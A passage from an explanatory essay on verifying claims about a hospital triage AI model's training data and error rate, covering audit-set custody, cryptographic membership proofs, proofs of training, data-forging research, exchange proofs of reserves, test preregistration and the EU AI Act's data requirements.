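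Secrecy can also leave wrong labels in place, since outsiders can't correct cases they never see. FrontierMath's faulty problems went uncorrected until 2026. A custodian can reduce the risk by having several people answer each question before the test. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, and that at least two people solved each task the foundation kept. For triage, two doctors could label each case independently and a third could settle disagreements. Publishing retired test sets also helps, because if the same doctors labelled both years' cases, a high error rate in last year's labels suggests that this year's may be unreliable too.

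Hospitals can divide an audit set among several custodians to limit leaks and bribery. Suppose five custodians hold 400 cases each, and one sells its part to a vendor whose model is right 80% of the time. If the model memorises those cases, it scores 100% on them and about 80% on the other four parts. Chance moves each score by only about 2 points, so the leak is obvious. The vendor could hide the leak by having the model memorise just enough cases to score 84% on the leaked part, but this would raise the model's overall score by less than 1 point.

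If each part comes from a different hospital, one part may contain easier cases. The custodians should therefore compare several vendors on the same five parts and look for a model that does unusually well on one of them when its competitors don't. This works only while most of the custodians are honest and independent of one another. If the vendor pays all five custodians, it may get the whole set. The hospitals could pay them instead, or charge every vendor the same fee and let someone else choose who holds the cases.

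## How could anyone show that nothing was left out?

An audit set can be incomplete even if its custodian keeps it secret and unchanged, because somebody may have removed the difficult cases before handing it over. The vendor dropped 300 of the original 2,300 visits, so the hospital would find none of those 300 even if it opened all 2,000 visits in the audit set.

To find omissions, the hospital has to start from a list that the vendor doesn't control and check whether its items are in the commitment. Financial auditors do this to find unrecorded debts, picking suppliers' invoices and looking for them in the company's books. To find invented sales, they work in the other direction, picking entries in the books and asking for the delivery notes. If the source hospitals have their own list of the 2,300 visits, 22 drawn at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 13% that are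 missing from the commitment.

With such a list, the hospital can test completeness as easily as genuineness. Completeness is still the hardest of the three properties to show, because often nobody has a list, or only the vendor does. A list also needs a rule about what belongs on it, and the rule must be specific enough that a missing visit would contradict it. If the rule is "all emergency visits to our three sites in 2025", a hospital can look for missing visits by comparing the data with billing records or checking for gaps in the visit numbers. "A broad selection of emergency visits" is too vague to check this way.

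### Proofs about what is in the commitment

The hospital can demand a membership proof for every visit on its list, showing that the visit's record is in the committed set. If the vendor can't provide one, the hospital should treat the record as missing.

A patient who refused to share her data may instead ask the vendor to prove that her visit was left out of the training set. For this non-membership proof, the vendor has to sort the records before committing to them, for instance by visit number, and prove that they are in order. Suppose her visit has the number 5,120,377. The vendor opens the records at positions 81,402 and 81,403, which have the numbers 5,120,361 and 5,120,402. Her visit would have to be between these two records, but their positions are adjacent, so it is not in the set. In a zero-knowledge version, the vendor proves that two such neighbours exist without revealing them.

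Both kinds of proof show only what is or isn't in the committed set. The vendor could train on the patient's visit, leave it out of that set, and still give her a valid proof of non-membership.

### What a proof of training rules out

A proof of training prevents this, because every step it covers uses only committed records. The final weights therefore depend only on the starting weights w_0, the committed records, their order and the public training rule. If a vendor added one undeclared visit to a batch, the weights would normally change and the proof of that step would fail. A patient who has both proofs knows that her record was not a direct input to the run that produced this model, which no practical amount of sampling could establish for one record in 200,000.

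The starting weights have to be random or public, as they are in Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' protocol. In Melissaris and colleagues' protocol, the training program takes only a dataset as input, so a vendor using it for triage cannot choose the starting weights.

With private starting weights, the guarantee loses most of its value, because undeclared data may have shaped them. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud mention the extreme case, in which a trainer declares that it started from the finished weights. Testing whether w_0 looks random isn't enough, because such tests are loose enough for a trainer to get past them with convenient weights. They instead compute the seed from the data:

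s = H(H(d_1), …, H(d_n), r).

Here H is a hash function, d_1 to d_n are the training records, and r is a number the trainer may choose, so it can run more than one experiment. A public program turns s into the starting weights and the order of the records. The trainer can try different values of r, but finding one that gives starting weights close to a particular finished model would take far too long.

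Undeclared data can also influence the committed records. Suppose the vendor has records of 60,000 visits that it had no right to use. It trains a private model on them, has that model generate 200,000 artificial visits, commits to these, and proves that it trained the triage model on them correctly, starting from random weights. The proof is valid and none of the 60,000 real visits is in the commitment, but everything the triage model has learned about emergency patients comes from those visits. The vendor could also commit to real, authorised visits and have the private model write only the labels.

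To rule this out, the hospital would need to know how each record was produced. The vendor could prove how it trained the private model, but then the hospital would have to ask the same question about that model's data. The hospital can stop asking only when it reaches records that somebody outside the company vouches for.

Training settings can also carry information from undeclared data, but very little. If the vendor tries 1,000 combinations of settings and keeps the one that does best on a hidden dataset, its choice conveys no more information than ten yes-or-no answers.

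### How exchanges prove what they owe

Cryptocurrency exchanges have tried to prove completeness to millions of people. An exchange owes its customers the coins they deposit. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 without enough assets to pay its customers, and its competitors began to advertise "proofs of reserves".

An exchange can show its assets fairly easily, because anyone can look up on a blockchain how much each address holds. The difficulty is the debts, which exist only in the company's own database. As Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, explain, large exchanges such as Binance, Kraken and OKX now proceed in three steps:

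1. The exchange publishes a commitment to all customers' balances, and each customer can check that their own balance is included.
2. It proves that the committed balances add up to no more than some total X.
3. It proves that it owns assets worth at least X.

An early design by Maxwell and Todd handles the first two steps with a Merkle tree that also adds up the balances. Suppose four customers have 5, 3, 8 and 4 coins. The tree combines the first two into a node with the sum 8 and the other two into a node with the sum 12, so the root shows 20. If the exchange leaves out the customer with 8 coins, the root shows 12. All the sums are still correct, and only that customer can see that a balance is missing. The exchange could also hide the 8 coins by inventing a customer with a balance of −8, so later designs make it prove that no balance is negative.

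The protection therefore depends on how many customers check. If each owner checks independently with the same probability, the formula for spot checks also gives the chance that at least one owner of an omitted account notices. If 1,000 accounts are omitted and each owner has a 0.5% chance of checking, the chance that at least one notices is about 99%.

| Omitted accounts | 0.05% of owners check | 0.5% of owners check | 5% of owners check |
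|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |

An exchange that has to hide $100 million is less likely to be caught if it omits ten accounts with $10 million each than 1,000 smaller ones, unless rich customers check much more often. Nobody seems sure how often customers check. Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, assume that at most 0.1% do so when they have to run a cryptographic program. They propose a public list that customers can simply read, and assume between 0.5% and 5% would check it. These rates are guesses, and the improvement calculated for the proposed system comes entirely from the difference between them.

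The formula also assumes that customers check at random. Mohamed and Karame object that an exchange may be able to predict who won't check, and that it can also ask customers not to check. In their example, shortly before the proof, the exchange offers a customer, Alice, early access to her money if she lets it record her balance as zero. Alice risks nothing, because if she later doubts that the exchange will pay, she can still check and complain as a victim.

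One remedy is to let the exchange change a customer's balance only with that customer's signature. Outside auditors check the signatures without seeing the balances. A customer would have to sign for a withdrawal, so she could no longer claim that the exchange had cheated her. A prototype handled 369 changes per second for 65,536 customers, about a hundred times as many as Notus, the most advanced earlier system. Large exchanges may need about a million changes in three minutes, or 5,500 per second.

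Accountants also issued reports on exchanges' reserves, and regulators criticised these reports. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises auditors in the United States. In the PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), its investor protection staff wrote that such reports probably don't cover what the company owes or whether it borrowed the assets for the day. Management may also choose which procedures the accountant carries out and whether to publish the results. The staff concluded that the reports are not audits and give investors no meaningful assurance. The SEC, the US securities regulator, also warns investors not to mistake such reports for audits.

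Some firms had already withdrawn. Accounting Today names Armanino and Prager Metis, which offered this kind of assurance at least until their client FTX collapsed. Mazars paused its work for all cryptocurrency clients within weeks of Binance hiring it, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies*.

The complaint about missing debts applies to reports that cover only assets. A committed list of balances that customers can check addresses it, at least in part. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a list doesn't prevent a company from borrowing coins. Mohamed and Karame note that exchanges have typically left long intervals between proofs, such as a month, so a company can borrow coins for the day of a proof and return them the next day.

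### Who would notice a missing record?

The exchange's customers make good checkers because they know their own balances, have statements to prove them, and lose money if the exchange leaves them out. Few people are in that position with medical data. A patient whose visit is missing from the vendor's audit set probably doesn't know it should be there, and she loses nothing if it isn't. The source hospital is better placed because it knows which visits it supplied. But if the vendor pays the hospital for records, the hospital may not want to complain.

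| What is missing | Who could notice | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's balance at an exchange | The customer | An account statement and a membership proof |
| A difficult visit in the vendor's audit set | The source hospital | Its own list of the visits it supplied |
| A photograph in the declared training data | The photographer | The photograph, a non-membership proof and a proof of training |
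| A bad result from a test that a custodian ran | The custodian | Its own record of the test |
| A bad result from a test on the vendor's own computers | Nobody outside the company | |

The photographer in the table doesn't need other photographers to check, because her question is only about her own work.

Cryptography offers no substitute in the last row's case. If the vendor tests its model in private and deletes a bad result, no outsider has a statement to compare with the published record. An employee might report the deletion, or a court might order the vendor to hand over its logs, but the hospital can't rely on either.

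### Looking for traces in the weights

If the vendor won't produce a full proof of training, an auditor can look for signs of undeclared data in the model itself. In 2023, Choi and colleagues tried this with the trainer's cooperation. The trainer gives a trusted auditor the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor then looks for memorisation. For a text d and weights W, it calculates

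M(d, W) = average loss on texts held back from training − loss on d,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, memorisation of a text was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on it, and then faded.

To help detect texts that the trainer declared but never used, the auditor measures how much the model's memorisation of each text rose between two checkpoints. The auditor then finds the threshold below which 10% of the rises for held-back texts fall. About 10% of the texts that the trainer skipped will also fall below this threshold, but few of the texts that it used will. So if 4% of the declared texts are below the threshold, the trainer skipped at most 40% of them. In the experiments, the method consistently distinguished honest training from runs that had skipped as little as 5%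 of a segment, and the auditor needed only 1% of the data.

Undeclared extra texts are harder to find, because the auditor can't test how well the model remembers texts the auditor doesn't have. When the researchers secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more in program code, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. But the weights moved further than normal in that segment, and retraining it on the declared data produced visibly different weights. The researchers acknowledge that a trainer could still add a modest amount of data in a few segments without being caught. Their method also can't detect copyright violations.

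Retraining a step has a further weakness, because different records can move the weights in the same way. A training step averages the changes computed from the records in a batch. Suppose a model has a single weight, and one batch contains two records that would change it by 4 and 0, while another contains two that would change it by 3 and 1. Both batches move the weight by 2, so a trainer that used the first could claim to have used the second. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forging. They conclude that nobody can prove from the weights, or even from a log of the training steps, that a record was absent. An auditor has to check the procedure that the trainer actually ran.

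To pass as the real batch, a false one must change each of a model's millions of weights in the same way. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that existing forgeries don't match closely enough. Repeating an honest training step on different hardware also gives slightly different weights, but the forgeries' errors were often orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who tolerates only the normal variation between hardware would catch them. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding an exact forgery with valid records is infeasible even for simple models, but they haven't proved it.

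A zero-knowledge proof of training that uses whole-number arithmetic has no tolerance for numerical error, so an approximate forgery would fail. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving that a provider has removed records from a model, still includes defences against two published forging methods.

The most recent system, from *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), combines a complete log with random retraining. The trainer records every step in a chain, where each entry depends on the one before. An entry contains a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. The trainer's computer repeats a random 1% of the steps and compares the results. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter language model by at most 19%, far less than a zero-knowledge proof would. An auditor can then ask whether a particular text is in the recorded data.

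In tests, the system reliably caught added data, which the 2023 method often missed. But the additions were spread evenly over the run. If the system repeats 1% of the steps, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 falsified steps, but only about a 10% chance if there are ten. A trainer that put all its undeclared texts into a few steps would probably go undetected.

Liu and Sharma also assume that the auditor knows the starting weights, which deals with the private-weights problem. Their other main assumption, that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program that signs the log, is harder to accept. The program runs on the trainer's own machine, and its code is scrambled to prevent tampering.

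If a provider has neither committed to its data nor kept a log, an outsider can still submit a text and ask whether the model appears to have been trained on it. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes how the provider could answer without revealing the model. The provider calculates a score from the words in the text that the model rated least likely, then proves in zero knowledge whether the score is above a threshold. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data, but a low score is weak evidence that it wasn't, because training on a text once may have little effect on the score.

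### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers had a similar problem with trials that turned out badly and went unpublished. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before they enrol the first patient, so anyone can see if its results never appear.

A vendor could register its tests in the same way. Before each test, it would publish the commitments to the model and the audit set, the pass mark and a date for the result. A hospital that finds 20 registrations and one published score would ask about the other 19. It could also allow for the luck in picking the best of 20 scores, which requires knowing how many there were. The registry should count an overdue result as a failure, or the vendor could leave tests with bad results open forever.

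The registry must not lose entries, so it needs an append-only log, in which nobody can delete or change an entry without leaving evidence. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose falsely issued website certificates. The log is a Merkle tree whose operator regularly publishes the root. Suppose a hospital saves the root when the log has eight entries, and the log later grows to twelve. The operator provides one hash that covers the four new entries, and the hospital combines it with the old root. If the result is the new root, the first eight entries are unchanged.

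A dishonest operator could still show one log to the hospital and another to a regulator. Each would look consistent on its own, so the hospital and the regulator have to compare the roots they receive. Somebody also has to save the roots regularly. If nobody saved one after the ninth entry, the operator could replace that entry undetected.

These methods protect an entry once it is in the log, but they don't make the vendor create one. The vendor can run 20 tests in private, register the best one, and then repeat it for the record. The log would show one registration and one success. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard of certified training runs has the same gap because it depends on developers to submit their runs.

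Registration is therefore most useful when the vendor can't take the test without it. A custodian could withhold its cases until the vendor has made an entry, so that every attempt is recorded. If the hospital selects new patients after the registration, the vendor can't practice on them beforehand either. The registry must also check who is behind each entry, because a vendor with five subsidiaries could otherwise make four attempts under each name and show the hospital only the most successful subsidiary's record.

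## What would a full claim need, and is the proof still worth having?

Suppose the hospital wants the vendor to sign a contract stating that "this model errs on at most 9% of our patients and was trained only on consented records". A sample can support the first claim because an error rate is an average. The word "only" makes the second claim cover every training record, so a single record from a patient who had refused consent would make it false.

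### Building the claim

The parties would have to work in this order:

1. The source hospitals ask patients whether a company may train on their records. If a patient agrees, the hospital signs the record, its label and a statement of consent together.
2. The vendor commits to its training data and registers the commitment. A public beacon then issues the random seed, and the vendor trains from random starting weights.
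3. The vendor commits to the finished weights. It proves in zero knowledge that they came from this training run and that every committed record has a valid signature and a consent statement.
4. An inspector who works for neither the vendor nor the source hospitals picks 300 training records at random. The vendor opens them, and the inspector compares each one with the patient's file and consent form.
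5. The hospital draws 10,000 of its own emergency patients at random and has its doctors label the cases.
6. The vendor receives these cases and proves that the committed model gets at most 7% of them wrong.
7. Once the model is in use, the hospital challenges some of its answers, and the vendor proves that the committed model produced them.

The 9% follows from the sampling bound that Luck and colleagues use. The two sides agree on a target error rate of 5%. They add 2 percentage points for chance to get a cut-off of 7%, and another 2 to get a guarantee of 9%. With 10,000 cases, a model that errs on more than 9% of patients passes with a probability of at most 0.0007. If the vendor's model errs on 6% of the hospital's patients, it would fail fewer than one such audit in 10,000.

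| What has to hold | Chance of failure | What falls if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The proof system is sound and its software has no serious bug | Negligible for the mathematics, no number for the software | Both halves of the sentence |
| The source hospitals sign only real records of patients who agreed | No number | "consented" |
| The inspector's 300 records include a bad one if 1% of all records are bad | 5% | The estimate that over 99% of records are in order |
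| The vendor hasn't seen the 10,000 cases before committing | No number | "at most 9%", since the true rate could then be anything |
| The draw of the 10,000 cases doesn't flatter a bad model | At most 0.0007 per attempt | "at most 9%" |
| The doctors' labels are right | No number, unless other doctors relabel a sample | "errs": with 2% wrong labels, the true rate could reach 11% |
| The hospital's list covers all its patients | No number | "our patients": if 10% are missing, the rate could reach 18.1% |
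| Next year's patients resemble those on the list | No number | The claim is true only of past patients |
| The vendor uses the committed model at the bedside | Negligible for answers it proves, no number for the rest | "this model" |

The hospital can add up the probabilities it has. For instance, if it allows three attempts, a bad model has at most a 0.002 probability of passing by luck. But it can't calculate a probability for the full claim. A figure of "99.8% confidence" in a brochure would account only for unlucky draws, and a leak of the cases or a gap in the list is probably a much bigger risk.

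The inspector can't show that "only" is true either. Even if all 300 sampled records have consent, almost 2,000 others could lack it. "Only" depends on the source hospitals' signatures, and the inspector tests how far the hospital can rely on them.

One half of the sentence can usually be false without affecting the other. If a source hospital forged consent forms, the 9% figure would still hold, because the theorem by Luck and colleagues applies however the vendor produced its model. A hospital that cares only about the error rate therefore wouldn't need the signatures, the inspector or the proof of training.

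### What European law asks of the data

A hospital in the European Union would also want to know whether the vendor's data meet the legal standard for high-risk systems. Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

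This paragraph doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it.

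The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists emergency-department systems that prioritise patients under Annex III, provided they make no clinical assessment or diagnosis. The rules apply to such triage models from December 2027. A model that assesses patients clinically may count as a medical device, and the later date would then probably apply. The amending law, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

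| Words in Article 10(3) | What a proof could support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Every record has a signed field that says "emergency visit" | A doctor's judgement that such visits suit this model |
| Sufficiently representative | The shares of committed records by age, sex or complaint | The same shares among the hospital's patients, and a decision on how close is close enough |
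| Free of errors | No record is a duplicate or has an impossible value | A comparison with patient files, and second opinions on labels |
| Complete | The training set contains every record under a source's signed root | Evidence that the source left nothing out, and a decision on what the purpose requires |

No formula defines "sufficiently" or "as far as possible", so somebody has to choose a threshold before a vendor can prove that a dataset meets it. The legal meaning of "complete" also covers more than having no missing records. A dataset that contains every visit to three adult hospitals may still be incomplete for a model that will triage children.

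The sentence in the contract wouldn't show compliance with Article 10(3), because an error rate describes the model rather than its data, and that paragraph doesn't mention consent. Paragraph 2 is more relevant, since its requirements for providers cover where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected.

### Does a trusted party make the proof redundant?

Most of the assumptions without a number concern people, such as the staff who sign records and the doctors who label cases. A sceptic could conclude that the hospital should skip the cryptography and hire a firm it trusts. The vendor would open its records and weights to the firm under a confidentiality agreement. The firm would rerun the training, compare the records with patient files, test the model on the hospital's patients and sign a report. It might also notice things that a zero-knowledge proof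 can't reveal because nobody thought to write them into the relation, such as a folder of scripts that generate patient records.

The hospital doesn't have to trust an outsider about the error rate, because its own staff draw the cases, its doctors label them and its computer checks the proof. The objection has more force for a regulator or a patient, who didn't see the draw, and for the claim about consent, which depends on the source hospitals and the inspector.

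One real advantage of the proof is that nobody new has to see the vendor's secrets. The source hospitals already have their records, and the inspector sees only 300 out of 200,000. A trusted firm testing the model instead would hold a copy of everything, so a leak there could expose every patient as well as the product. Still, firms handle trade secrets every day, and the vendor of a small model may not mind sharing them. The secrecy also mainly benefits the vendor, which receives 10,000 of the hospital's patient records to run the model and prove its score. A trusted firm could run the same test without showing the vendor any of them.

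The proof also leaves each trusted party with a smaller job. An auditing firm has to understand machine learning, medicine and computer security, while a clerk at a source hospital only has to know whether a patient signed a form. The hospital could divide a plain audit between two firms, but both would need the data and the weights to confirm the training run, so every extra check creates another copy of the secrets.

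Dividing the work among several parties makes the result safer if only one of them needs to be honest. One version of the proof system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use depends on public numbers that many parties generate together from secret contributions. More than 75 parties had contributed by the time of their 2024 paper, and the numbers are safe if at least one of them was honest. The hospital and the vendor could use the same principle to choose audit cases from a fixed list. Each would commit to a random number, and the sum of the two would determine which cases are audited.

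The claim about consent is different because it depends on every source hospital being honest. If there are 20 hospitals and each has an independent 99% chance of being honest, the chance that all 20 are honest is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A plain audit has the same weakness, since the firm gets its consent forms from the same hospitals, but an experienced auditor may spot a forgery.

Defenders can also point out that other people can recheck a proof. Fifty other hospitals can use a firm's report only if they trust the firm. ZkAudit's proofs don't require any exchange with the vendor, so all fifty could check them, even if they suspected the first buyer of taking a bribe. This works well for the proof of training, which is the same for every buyer, but it wouldn't work with ZKBoost, whose proofs convince only a hospital that takes part in the protocol.

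Rechecking is less useful for the error rate, because other hospitals have different patients and each needs its own sample. In the protocol by Luck and colleagues, the audit cases are also part of the public statement, so anyone rechecking the proof must see the first hospital's 10,000 patient records. The first hospital could hide them behind a commitment, but then the others would have to trust that it drew the cases fairly.

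A firm could also require the vendor to publish hashes of its data and weights before anyone draws the audit cases, without requiring a zero-knowledge proof. Publishing the hashes takes almost no work. If the vendor added a zero-knowledge proof, the firm wouldn't need to see the weights or the full data, and people who distrust the firm could check the arithmetic. For one hospital that buys a small model from a vendor willing to open its files, the proof is probably not worth the extra work. It is worth more when the vendor refuses to open its files, or when many buyers share a model and can't agree on a firm.

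### Can both sides find someone to trust?

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that trusted third parties are rarely practical, because such a party needs access to trade secrets, highly specialised expertise and strong security. Often, no candidate has the trust of both the provider and the users. They also considered secure multi-party computation, but estimated that training an eight-layer image model this way might require sending 5 petabytes of data and cost $450,000 in network fees.

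They offer no survey of providers, so "rarely" is their judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted outside evaluators, though on terms that restrict what the evaluators may see or publish. The law can create a trusted party where the market doesn't supply one. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office may enter a company's premises, copy its data and appoint independent auditors. These powers cover certain systems built on general-purpose models and those that belong to very large online platforms, so they wouldn't reach a vendor with its own small triage model.

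Luck and colleagues also use an outside party, but its job is to keep supplying fresh test cases that are independent of the model and its training data. This auditor follows the protocol honestly but may be curious about the vendor's secrets, and it never sees the weights. Luck and colleagues support the need for fresh cases with a theorem and working attacks, and they consider secure audits unlikely with public test sets or with reused ones that the vendor has largely seen.

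Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an independent physical witness, since otherwise every commitment comes from the company that trains the model. They prefer an auditor-owned network tap to a network card that signs its own reports. The card would work in existing data centres, but an attacker could more easily compromise it through its firmware or supply chain. They estimate the extra cost to the company at $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run.

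They have international agreements in mind, where rival states may not find a firm they all trust. They cite inspections under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 without a verification system, as a counterexample. A hospital and a vendor in the same country can rely on courts and professional licences, so they have less need of a hardware witness.

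The three positions are compatible because they address different doubts. The hospital's claim of 9% needs what Luck and colleagues ask for, and "trained only on" needs a proof like ZkAudit's. Evidence for "consented" must come from the patients or the hospitals that treated them, whichever design the vendor chooses.
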